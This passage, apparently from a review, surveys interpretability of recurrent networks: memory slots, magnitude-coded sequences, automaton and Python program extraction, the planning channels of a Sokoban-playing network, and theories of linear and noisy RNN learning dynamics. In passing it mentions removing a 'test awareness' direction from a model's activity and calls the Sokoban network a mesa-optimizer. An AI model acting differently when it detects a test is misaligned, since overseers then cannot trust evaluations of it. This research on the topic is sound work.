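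In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) avoid this by confining the noise to the same few directions as the connections. They acknowledge that this choice suits the mathematics and does not reflect noise measured in brains. It lets them build a network that follows almost any chosen noisy system of a few variables. The low-rank equations have the form of an ordinary network with one hidden layer, which takes in the κ variables and gives their rates of change. This form lets them fit the rates directly, without unrolling the network through time. A network of 512 units reproduced the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables.

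They also split the trained weights into a symmetric and an asymmetric part. In a symmetric network, the connection from unit i to unit j has the same weight as the one from j to i, and the state always moves toward lower values of an energy function, so it can settle into a memory but can't cycle. Any cycling must come from the asymmetric part, including in a network they built to visit several stored states in a fixed order.

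### A slot for every item

*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023) also describes memory for ordered items as a kind of cycling, but aims to explain trained networks. The networks received a short series of vectors with entries of +1 or −1, then had to continue the series without further input by following a fixed linear rule, such as repeating it.

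In the proposed mechanism, each item has its own slot, meaning a separate set of directions in the hidden state. At every step the weights move each item into the slot in front and put the newly computed item in the last slot, which the output reads. With three one-number items, the rule for repeating is

(a, b, c) → (b, c, a)

After the inputs 1, −1, −1, the state is (1, −1, −1). The next states are (−1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1), so the last slot repeats the inputs 1, −1, −1.

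In a trained network each slot is spread over many units, so the shifting isn't visible in the raw weights. To find the slots, Karuvally and colleagues treat the network as linear. If W holds the recurrent weights and R the output weights, the output k steps from now will be

R Wᵏ h

where h is the current state. The directions that R reads give the last slot, those that RW reads give the slot whose item comes out next, and so on. Karuvally and colleagues can also trace the slots forwards from the input weights, and they discard directions that fade. When they rewrite W in terms of the slots, the shifts become visible.

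The method is useful where a search for fixed points reveals little. The only fixed points of the repeating rule are states with three equal entries, such as (1, 1, 1), so listing them would give little sign that the network stores ordered items. Karuvally and colleagues say that the usual analysis becomes intractable when many directions neither settle nor fade.

They trained networks of 64 and 128 units on four tasks and compared the eigenvalues of the trained weights with those of the proposed mechanism. Thirteen combinations of task, network size and training penalty had an average accuracy of at least 94%, and 12 of them had eigenvalues at almost exactly the predicted angles. The average error was between 0.0005 and 0.0112.

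Much of this agreement follows from the task, because any linear network that repeats three arbitrary items forever must have eigenvalues that equal 1 when cubed. So the match is better evidence that a linear description suits these networks than that training arranged the items in slots. The exception was a 64-unit network that reached 97% accuracy with a matrix of lower rank than the theory requires. Karuvally and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of dimensions that forced the network to store items in overlapping directions.

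### Items of different sizes

A network short of space can also store all its items along the same directions, each at a different magnitude. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found this in small GRUs trained to repeat up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). While repeating the symbols, the network received each output as its next input.

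Two units are enough to show how this works. Let A be the direction (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and C be (−1, 0), and store the sequence B, A, C at sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01:

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (0.09, 1)

The state points almost exactly along B, so the network outputs B and then subtracts it, leaving (0.09, 0), which points along A. Subtracting 0.1 × A leaves (−0.01, 0), which points along C. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. In the small GRUs, the gates let in less of each new symbol than of the one before, which produces the decreasing sizes.

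This resembles the stack that Siegelmann and Sontag stored in the digits of one number, except that items come out in the order they went in. Weiss and colleagues doubted that training would produce such a delicate code. Here it did, though only for nine items.

Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations of how the network stores a sequence by editing the hidden state after the network had read one. If an explanation is right, they should be able to use it to replace an item and have the network repeat the altered sequence. The first explanation used a separate set of directions for each symbol, the second a separate set for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the third a shared set of directions with a different size for each position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked.

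| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A size for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Large networks have something like the slots of Episodic Memory Theory, but the two smallest do not. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because editing by size also works on large networks that clearly use separate directions. Csordás and colleagues think this is because all the networks close their gates in order, which a set of sizes can imitate. So the case for storage by size in the small networks also depends on the other two edits failing and on how gradually the gates close.

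The limited number of units only partly explains why the networks did not use separate directions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 units can represent in separate directions. But networks of the same size did use separate directions when they did not receive their own outputs during the repetition. The feedback seems to matter because it indicates which symbol to subtract next.

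### What linear methods would miss

Many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, assume that a network represents each concept as a direction. The Google DeepMind team made the same assumption when it subtracted a direction for test awareness from a model's activity. In a network that uses size to store each item's position, subtracting the direction for B would disturb every B in the sequence. A sparse autoencoder might find a direction for each symbol, but B in the first and third positions would appear as a single feature with a strength of 1.01. Someone would have to know the code to read the positions from that number.

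Researchers often train a probe, a small separate model, to read some piece of information from the hidden state. If the probe fails, they may wrongly conclude that the information is absent. Csordás and colleagues found that standard probes could not recover the sequence from their 64-unit GRUs, whether the probes were linear or a more flexible nonlinear kind that predicted all the symbols at once. A probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time recovered it with 98% accuracy.

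The low-rank equations have this problem too. They may describe exactly how κ changes without showing that its first few digits hold one item and the next few another.

One counterexample refutes the claim that networks represent everything as directions, but it doesn't show how common exceptions are. Storage by size suits a network that recalls items in order or in reverse, but not one that must look up any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues found that their larger GRUs didn't need it. They suspect that large language models may still use something similar, because these models have far more concepts to represent than dimensions, but did not test this.

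## Can the learned algorithm be written out as a program?

A program is an explanation that anyone can test by running it on a new input and comparing its output with the network's. Researchers have been extracting programs from recurrent networks since the early 1990s, mostly as finite automata. More recently, they have extracted ordinary computer code and recovered much of the planning method used by a network that plays a puzzle game.

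### Turning hidden states into a table

A finite automaton has a short list of states, while a recurrent network's hidden states are vectors that may never repeat exactly. To extract an automaton, researchers group the vectors, treat each group as one state, and record which group each symbol leads to from each state.

Treating a group of hidden-state vectors as a single state is exact when all the vectors in the group are identical. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that if two strings bring a network to the same hidden state, any further symbols will have the same effect after both. When the vectors are only close, someone has to decide how close they must be to count as the same state.

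Suppose the one-unit memory with w = 2 starts at +0.96 and receives only inputs of 0 and pulses of +2.5 and −2.5. If a researcher sorts its states by sign, a positive pulse always leads to the positive group, a negative pulse always leads to the negative group, and an input of 0 leaves the group unchanged. A two-state automaton therefore describes the unit's sign exactly.

The same grouping is too coarse for pulses of +1 and −1. The states 0.96 and 0.42 belong to the same group, but a pulse of −1 leaves the first positive and makes the second negative.

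*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) credits Giles and co-workers with the first extractions of this kind, in 1991 and 1992. They clustered the hidden states of networks trained on simple artificial languages and usually recovered the right automaton. The same paper cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language must organize its states to match the language's automaton. Researchers still have to find out whether a given network has learned the language robustly.

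### The network as a teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid choosing the groups in advance. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, in which a learner works out an automaton by asking a teacher two types of question. The learner can ask whether a string belongs to the language, or propose an automaton and ask whether it is right. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string that it misclassifies.

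Suppose the teacher is a network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. The learner finds that the network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so the automaton needs at least two states. The network's outputs for 0, 10 and 11 show where each symbol leads from each state. The learner then proposes the two-state automaton for parity.

The first type of question is easy to answer by running the network on the string. The second is much harder, since there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues build another automaton directly from the network's hidden states, beginning with all the states in one group, and compare it with the learner's automaton. When the two automata classify a string differently, the researchers run the network on that string. If the learner's automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample and the learner revises its automaton. If the grouping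 is wrong, the researchers split a group and compare again.

Every counterexample found this way is a real error, and every state in the learner's automaton reflects a difference in how the network treats actual strings. But Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee equivalence to the network, since they can match each other while both differ from it.

The usual benchmark for extraction is a set of seven small languages that Tomita introduced in 1982. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with two layers of 100 units on each language, and their method extracted the correct automaton every time in under two seconds. They then trained GRUs on random 10-state automata with three symbols. Most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and on average they agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols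 long. An older method, which splits each unit's range into two halves, could not finish in 1,000 seconds. With 50 units, it has 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) possible groups.

The search for counterexamples also revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A GRU trained on balanced parentheses scored 100% on about 44,600 training strings, but the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling found neither error in the same time.

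### Merging states from a fixed sample

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, do not use the second type of question. They take a fixed sample of strings, record the network's hidden state and output after every symbol, and arrange these records in a tree with one state for each prefix. They then merge two states of the tree if the network's outputs there are the same and its hidden states point in almost the same direction.

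For example, suppose a language contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. The single string abab produces a tree with five states, for the empty string, a, ab, aba and abab. The network accepts at the first, third and fifth. If its hidden states at those three points are nearly the same, the three tree states merge into one, and the states for a and aba merge into another. The resulting two-state loop also accepts ababab and every longer repetition, none of which were in the sample.

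Merrill and Tsilivis trained vanilla recurrent networks of 100 units on the Tomita languages. They extracted automata from 300 strings of 10 symbols and tested them on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The table shows the percentage of test strings on which each automaton agreed with the network. It compares merging with clustering, which groups the hidden states without using the tree. The state counts exclude the dead state, which the automaton enters when no further symbols could make the string valid.

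| Language | Accepted strings | States needed | Clustering | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a's | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | ab, repeated | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | No odd run of a's with an odd run of b's anywhere after it | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | No aaa | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | An even number of a's and of b's | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | Counts of a's and b's that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
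| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any run may be empty) | 4 | 57.35 | 99.62 |

On language 7, merging found exactly the right automaton in three of five runs. Merrill and Tsilivis do not treat their results as directly comparable with those of Weiss and colleagues, because a method that can keep querying the network has an advantage over one limited to a fixed sample. Merging is simpler and takes less computation, but it cannot search for strings like "25.net".

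It also led to the unexpected finding that the networks kept simplifying their internal states after their test scores could no longer improve. They reached perfect accuracy after one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis continued training for about 20 more. On language 6, they needed far fewer strings to extract the right automaton after 20 passes than after two, although accuracy was 100% both times. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall with further training, apart from some sudden jumps.

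Merrill and Tsilivis suggest, as a speculation, that the weights keep growing and push the tanh units towards −1 and +1, where a network behaves more like an automaton. Raising w from 2 to 5 in the one-unit memory has this effect. A pulse of −1 then lowers the state only from 0.9999 to 0.9993, however many times it is repeated, and the in-between states that spoiled the two-group automaton disappear. (So does the unit's ability to flip after three such pulses, so this is only a partial analogy.)

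Researchers have since extended extraction beyond small alphabets and simple automata. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles very large or even infinite alphabets, such as decimal numbers. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses tree automata, which another group had used in 2021 to extract grammars for nested structures.

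### From a network to Python

An automaton that adds or compares numbers can have a huge table of states even when one line of code would do the same job. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) therefore built MIPS, a system that automatically turns a small recurrent network into Python code.

MIPS first trains networks of various sizes on the task and keeps the smallest it can find that gets every example in a large test batch right. Of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, 16 needed only one hidden unit, and the hardest needed 81.

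Next, MIPS simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour. This is possible because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, units in the 100-unit memory can change sign without affecting what it stores. MIPS rewrites the recurrent matrix so that the units interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

The third step replaces the continuous hidden state with bits or whole numbers. MIPS runs the network on its data and records the hidden states. If they form 2, 4 or 8 tight clusters, it treats them as 1, 2 or 3 bits. If they form a regular grid, it treats them as whole numbers. Suppose a single unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, and each value is 1.5 times a whole number, plus 0.2, so the unit is storing the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

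The network's update is now a table that gives the next bits or numbers for each combination of state and input. In the last step, MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table, then puts that formula into a Python loop.

For binary addition, the network reads two numbers one digit at a time, starting with the smallest digit. Its two hidden units fall into four clusters. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling these with two bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. One bit turns out to be the output and the other the carry:

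output = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

Here c and d are the current digits, and the XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. To add 6 (binary 110) and 3 (binary 11), the program goes through these steps:

| Step | c | d | Carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
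| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from the last step to the first, is 1001, which is 9 in decimal. This is the method children use to add on paper, and the network learned it from examples alone.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest language model when Michaud and colleagues ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and 19 went unsolved. The comparison was not meant to show that MIPS is a better programmer. Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks could not learn, and they gave GPT-4 Turbo only three attempts at each task. Current language models are also far better at writing code than GPT-4 Turbo was.

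The cases where MIPS failed are more informative about the networks. In some, the hidden states were almost on a grid, but noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong numbers into the table. A person might still guess the formula, but a search for an exact match fails. Other networks, such as the one trained to report which number had appeared most often so far, kept a continuous quantity instead of whole numbers, which MIPS cannot represent. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues say that MIPS came close to succeeding in many of the failed cases.

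Even a correct program may be odd. One generated program keeps a running total by starting at 884, subtracting each new number, and outputting 884 minus the result. More importantly, MIPS explains only networks that it has trained to be as small as possible. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* also changes the network and its training to make extraction easier, because it aims to produce an accurate program, not to explain an existing network. Neither approach shows that a program can be extracted from a large network trained for another purpose.

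### A network that plans

The most complicated recurrent network explained in comparable detail plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network has 1.29 million parameters and learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a model of how moves change the board.

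The network's three LSTM layers store their hidden state as a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square. The same small set of weights connects every square to its neighbours, and each layer updates three times before each move. In 2019 Guez and co-workers, who designed the network, found that it solved more puzzles when it had extra updates before its first move, and argued that it was planning.

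In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to look for the network's plans. For each square, a probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. The predictions were over 90% accurate for moves up to 50 steps ahead. The network also tended to walk in circles at the start of a puzzle, and the plan the probes read changed 60% faster while it circled, which suggests that circling gave it more time to plan.

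Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found similar plans in another network of this design. Probes given only the state at a single square did almost as well as probes also given the states of its neighbours, so the plan for each square is stored at that square. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

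A probe can read information that the network doesn't use, so Taufeeque and colleagues edited the hidden state until the box probe read a different direction, then checked whether the network pushed the box that way. On average, it did so in 49.3% of cases. Some of the attempted pushes would have led to an obvious dead end, which the network avoids. When they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. A probe that predicted the player's own movements was fairly accurate, but edits based on it succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count. The network usually abandoned a bad plan once the editing stopped.

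In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then explained the 2024 network from its weights. They inspected each of its 96 channels. A channel consists of one number from the hidden state at every square of the board. Many channels had a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means a box on that square will be pushed right. Directly editing the box channels changed the move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the probe, and editing the player channels did so in 53.2%.

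The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. Suppose a box on square 1 of an empty corridor has to reach a target on square 6. The visible board first activates the "box right" channel at squares 1 and 5. In a simplified version where each update extends a path by one square, squares 2 and 4 become active next, then square 3, which completes the path. Weaker connections between channels for different directions allow the path to turn. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a dead-end path and erase it.

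When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a puzzle with two equally good routes. When they deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This revises the team's 2024 conclusion. They had found no sign that the network held several plans at once and doubted, with low confidence, that it searched among them.

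The explanation also predicted a way to make the network solve larger puzzles. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its paths tended to fade on larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. This is only one puzzle, but an account that merely fitted the 10 × 10 boards would have given them no reason to change those weights.

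Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Safety researchers introduced the term in 2019, when they had no examples. The label seems reasonable if spreading and suppressing paths counts as optimizing, but the network does not appear to add up the step penalties for each plan. Training penalized it for every step, yet the path channels do not record a path's length. The network tends to take short routes because they usually connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take a longer one.

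They describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, and they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Wiping the stored values of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, and wiping the other 37 still reduced it by 10.5%. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other trained networks. But the labelled parts and rules do not form a program that could play in the network's place, so nobody can yet count how often moves based on the explanation would differ from the network's.

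### What a matching program proves

A program extracted from a network can perform the task correctly without describing how the network behaves. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs automatically, to prove that their addition program is correct for every pair of 10-digit binary numbers. The proof doesn't cover the network, whose accuracy was measured by testing. It got a perfect score on a batch of 65,536 examples, but there are about a million possible pairs. Testing the network on all of them would be feasible, but would not show whether it can add 11-digit numbers.

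A correct program is enough if it will replace the network, but it can be misleading if the network stays in use. The LSTM that learned to count a's and b's was reliable up to 256 of each, while a program with an exact counter would never fail. The two would agree on every short string, so a reader who relied on the program would wrongly expect the LSTM to handle long strings too.

Small errors can produce this kind of failure even in a single unit. Suppose a unit starts at 1 after a pulse, multiplies its state by 0.99 at every step, and outputs "on" while the state is above 0.5. Consecutive states are so close that an extraction method might well merge them into one permanent "on" state. The resulting automaton would be right for 68 steps and wrong from the 69th, so tests on strings of 50 symbols would not detect the error.

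Random tests can also miss errors when the network accepts very few strings. A network that accepts only repetitions of ab accepts just one of the 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 a's and b's, so an automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly agree with it on random strings of that length. Clustering produced such an automaton from the email network. If 1,000 random tests find no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%, but only for strings drawn in the same way.

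A proof that covers inputs of every length has to show that the groups of hidden states never mix. For the one-unit memory with pulses of 2.5, the proof is short. The state h is always between −1 and 1, so 2h is between −2 and 2, and a pulse of 2.5 in either direction decides the sign of the total. Without a pulse, tanh(2h) has the same sign as h. Each step therefore matches the automaton, whatever the previous steps were. Proving the same for hundreds of interacting units is much harder, and Weiss and colleagues left such guarantees to future work.

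Some networks may not be describable by any short program. The rule for the simple email addresses fits on one line, but Weiss and colleagues queried the LSTM for nearly three minutes and extracted a 134-state automaton that did little better than guessing on the training strings. They suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. If so, Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compression can apply even when the task has a short description.

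## Can theory predict what training will produce?

Extracting a correct program from a network doesn't explain why gradient descent produced that program and not another that fits the data equally well. For example, a network that must keep a fading sum of its inputs can store it along one slow direction of its hidden state, or pass each input along a chain of units and add up the delayed copies. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) show in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* that the chain's error falls exponentially as the chain gets longer. Yet the networks they trained from small random weights formed a slow direction. The task allows both mechanisms, so the reason these networks formed one and not the other must lie in the training.

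Researchers can derive most of the course of training only for linear networks. Even in these networks, the weights follow nonlinear equations during training because the output depends on powers of the recurrent weights.

### One unit learns how fast to forget

The smallest case is a single linear unit in continuous time:

dh/dt = −c h + x

After a pulse of size 1, the state fades as e^(−ct), so c is the decay rate and 1/c is the time constant. Suppose the unit should forget at the rate c\* instead. If the input is white noise, meaning that its values at different moments are unrelated, the average squared error is the squared gap between the two fading curves, added up over time:

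L(c) = ∫ (e^(−ct) − e^(−c\*t))² dt = 1/(2c) − 2/(c + c\*) + 1/(2c\*)

Gradient descent in very small steps moves c against the slope of L. With s as the training time, this gives

dc/ds = 1/(2c²) − 2/(c + c\*)²

The right-hand side is zero when c = c\*, negative when c is larger and positive when it is smaller. The unit therefore always ends up with the correct decay rate, but the approach is very uneven. When c\* is close to 0, which means a long memory, the equation is nearly dc/ds = −3/(2c²), and its solution is

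c³ = c₀³ − 9s/2

where c₀ is the starting rate. The table follows a unit that starts at c = 1.

| Share of training time | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay rate c | 1 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Time constant | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |

The memory hardly lengthens for most of training, then lengthens very quickly. Bordelon and colleagues offer this as a minimal model of the long plateaus and sudden improvements that people see when training recurrent networks.

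The formula also shows why the plateau takes so many steps to cross. Near the target, the curvature of L is 1/(2c\*³), so gradient descent with a fixed learning rate can settle there only if the rate is below 4c\*³. For a time constant of 100, that limit is 0.000004, and the unit then needs more than 50,000 steps to reach the target.

### From one unit to a linear network

Bordelon and colleagues trained the input, recurrent and output weights of a 250-unit linear network on the same task. They found that, with small starting weights, training soon reduces to nearly the same problem, although a network that large could in principle have behaved quite differently.

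At first the input and output weights each grow in proportion to the other, so both turn toward the average of their starting directions. Meanwhile, the recurrent matrix grows along that direction until one eigenvalue separates from the cluster of other eigenvalues. From then on, the decay rate and the overall signal strength are enough to describe the learning. The eigenvalue's predicted path closely matched the simulation. The trained network is close to a line attractor, except that its memory fades at the rate the task requires.

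This predicts a mechanism from the task, the architecture and the starting weights, but prediction becomes difficult as soon as the task has more than one time scale. When the network must learn a fading oscillation, two eigenvalues leave the cluster. If the starting weights are very small, the eigenvalues emerge one after the other along the negative real axis, collide, and move off as a complex pair. With three time constants, they collide and separate repeatedly, and Bordelon and colleagues can't yet predict the path the eigenvalues take. Text has dependencies over a few words, a few sentences and whole chapters. The theory also assumes unlimited training data and white-noise inputs, although text is far from white noise.

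### What a linear network learns first

Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, ask how the timing of useful information affects learning. Their network reads T items and then gives one output. Let sᵢ be the strength of the correlation between the item at position i and the wanted output, along one direction of the data. Under their assumptions each direction has its own separate loss, which is, up to a constant factor,

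E = ½ Σᵢ (sᵢ − p b^(T−i))²

Here b is the recurrent weight for that direction, and p is the product of its input and output weights.

If b starts below 1, the gradients from early items vanish as usual, so the network first learns features of the data that correlate with the output both strongly and late in the sequence. In a linear network without recurrence, the order of learning depends only on the strength of the correlation.

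The formula also gives the weights at which training should end. The fit is perfect if sᵢ changes by a constant factor from each item to the next. If later items matter more, b is below 1 and the network is stable. If each item must count 10% more than the one after it, b has to be 1.1, so learning the task pushes the network toward exploding activity, whatever its starting weights.

A network that fits its training data perfectly may also fail on sequences of other lengths. To output the sum of its inputs, a network needs b = 1 and p = 1, which work for any length. To output the mean of four inputs, it needs b = 1 and p = 1/4, so on 100 inputs its answer is 25 times too large. Proca and colleagues trained networks on sequences of four items and tested them on sequences of up to 100. As predicted, the sum network made no errors, and the mean network's errors grew with length.

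When no setting of the weights fits the data, training may remove the network's memory. If only the first and last items in a sequence matter, a recurrent weight b that carries the first item to the end also carries everything in between, which adds error. Training reduces b to almost zero if the first item is not important enough relative to the last. For sequences of more than three items, the switch between remembering and forgetting is abrupt.

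Proca and colleagues assume that the items are uncorrelated, that the relevant directions stay the same throughout the sequence, and that the weights already line up with those directions when training begins. They dropped the first and third assumptions in the test with sums and means, and the predictions still held. But a sum is about the simplest thing a recurrent network can learn, and the order in which a network learns the patterns in text could depend on correlations between words that the theory leaves out.

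What training produces could also depend on whether a network's outputs affect its later inputs. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) reports that two otherwise identical linear networks follow markedly different learning paths when only one has this feedback.

### What noise adds

A theory from October 2026 puts random noise inside the network. In the simplest version in Vastola and Rajan (2026), *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, the input and output strengths stay fixed at 1, and training adjusts only the decay rate. The loss is half of L(c), with one term enlarged by the noise level σ²:

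J(c) = (1 + σ²)/(4c) − 1/(c + c\*) + 1/(4c\*)

A slow unit accumulates noise for longer, so the noise costs more as c falls. The best decay rate is

c = c\* √(1 + σ²) / (2 − √(1 + σ²))

With no noise, the trained decay rate is c\*. At σ² = 1, it is about 2.4 c\*, so the trained memory is less than half as long as the task requires. At σ² = 3, the denominator reaches zero, and training drives the decay rate up without limit, leaving no memory.

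A network that can also adjust its input and output weights can reduce the noise in another way, by amplifying the input and shrinking the output by the same factor. If training penalizes large weights, as it often does, this works only up to a critical noise level, above which the output strength falls to zero.

Noise also affects which solution training finds. A linear network without noise has an enormous number of equally good solutions, and the one it reaches depends on its random starting weights. Adding noise turns the weights toward the least noisy directions, so the starting weights matter much less. Vastola and Rajan keep the other simplifications of the noise-free theory, including a linear network, white-noise input, one time constant and tiny starting weights. Their noise is also meant to represent noise in brain cells, and a language model usually has nothing comparable in its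 hidden state apart from rounding errors and whatever randomness engineers add during training.

### Why training makes low-rank changes

Most trained networks start from random weights that are not tiny. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained 256-unit tanh networks on three tasks from neuroscience. One was a two-bit version of the memory task that Sussillo and Barak studied, another was modelled on the monkeys' choice between motion and colour, and the third was to compare two pulses separated by a delay. They then split the trained recurrent matrix into its starting value and the change:

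W = W₀ + ΔW

Training placed no limit on the weight change ΔW, which could have altered every connection independently. But a ΔW of rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the loss below 5% of its starting value.

To find out why, Schuessler and colleagues analysed a linear network with a constant input. Let m be its input weights and w its output weights. If the network starts with no recurrent connections and must produce the output ẑ, the first step of gradient descent changes the matrix in proportion to

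ẑ w mᵀ

This matrix has rank one and strengthens the connections from units that receive the input to units that drive the output. Later steps can combine only the same two vectors, so the rank of ΔW never exceeds two. The first component grows linearly with training time, while the second grows as the cube of training time. On this task, the network solves the problem with the first component before the second is large enough to matter.

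Random starting connections increase the number of available directions, but the first change still has rank one. They also speed up learning. In the first-order theory, connections of strength g multiply the learning time by (1 − g²)², which is 0.41 for g = 0.6. This applies when g is below 1, so that the network is stable. The nonlinear networks also learned faster as g increased, until they became chaotic.

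But training fits the low-rank change to the particular random matrix the network started with. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW alone, performance fell sharply unless the starting connections were very weak. A researcher who studied only ΔW would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

A test closer to practice used a two-layer LSTM trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Each layer had 256 units, but the network kept its final accuracy when the change made by training was reduced to rank 10 and added to the random starting weights. Approximating the whole trained weight matrix, starting weights included, took more than half the full rank to reach the same accuracy. This supports the claim for a real data set, but classifying sentiment requires little more than keeping a running total. The explanation depends on having few input and output directions,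 so it gives no reason to expect such a small rank in a model that chooses the next word from tens of thousands.

### When a fixed point loses its stability

Nonlinear networks can acquire mechanisms that linear ones don't have, such as a self-sustaining rhythm. DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, watched one develop in vanilla networks of 32 units. The networks received random sequences of the symbols a and b. The correct answer to b was always state 2, while the correct answer to a alternated every five steps between state 1 ("day") and state 2 ("night"). The input gave no indication of the time, so the network had to keep track of it internally.

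All the networks learned in three phases. They quickly mastered *b*, but their accuracy on *a* stayed only slightly above 50% for at least half the training on average. It then rose from below 65% to above 90% in a fraction of that time, before slowly improving to over 99%.

DelMastro and colleagues searched for fixed points at every training step, holding the input at one symbol. Early on, each symbol had a single stable fixed point, and the state spiralled into it. As training continued, the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian grew and the spiral took longer to fade. When the eigenvalue's size passed 1, the fixed point became unstable, and a lasting loop with a period close to ten steps appeared around it. Over 15 runs, the eigenvalue's size averaged close to 1 when accuracy on *a* passed 75%.

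A rough calculation shows why the two events should nearly coincide. With an eigenvalue of size 0.9, a rhythm used as a clock keeps less than 0.2% of its size over the 60 steps of a training sequence. At 0.99 it keeps about 55%, which may be enough. Over 180 steps, a rhythm at 0.99 would keep only 16%, so a larger eigenvalue should be needed. When DelMastro and colleagues used sequences of that length, the eigenvalue was indeed larger by the time accuracy rose.

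They also trained networks to respond to the time since the last symbol instead of the time of day. Here the plateau ended when a second stable fixed point appeared, rather than a loop. So the type of bifurcation depended on what the network had to store.

These experiments explain why learning was sudden, but they don't predict when the bifurcation will happen or prove that it must. Searching for fixed points at every training step is slow, and DelMastro and colleagues warn that it may not be feasible for tasks with longer dependencies. They also warn that the analysis may not apply to other tasks. The search requires holding the input constant, but text input changes from one token to the next.

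### Learning that ends chaos

A mean-field theory can go further and predict the course of learning in a large nonlinear network, if the learning is simple enough. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, September 2026) starts with a random tanh network whose gain of 1.3 makes it chaotic. Training changes only the output weights. The network's output feeds back to all the units through fixed random connections, and the task is to hold that output at a constant value.

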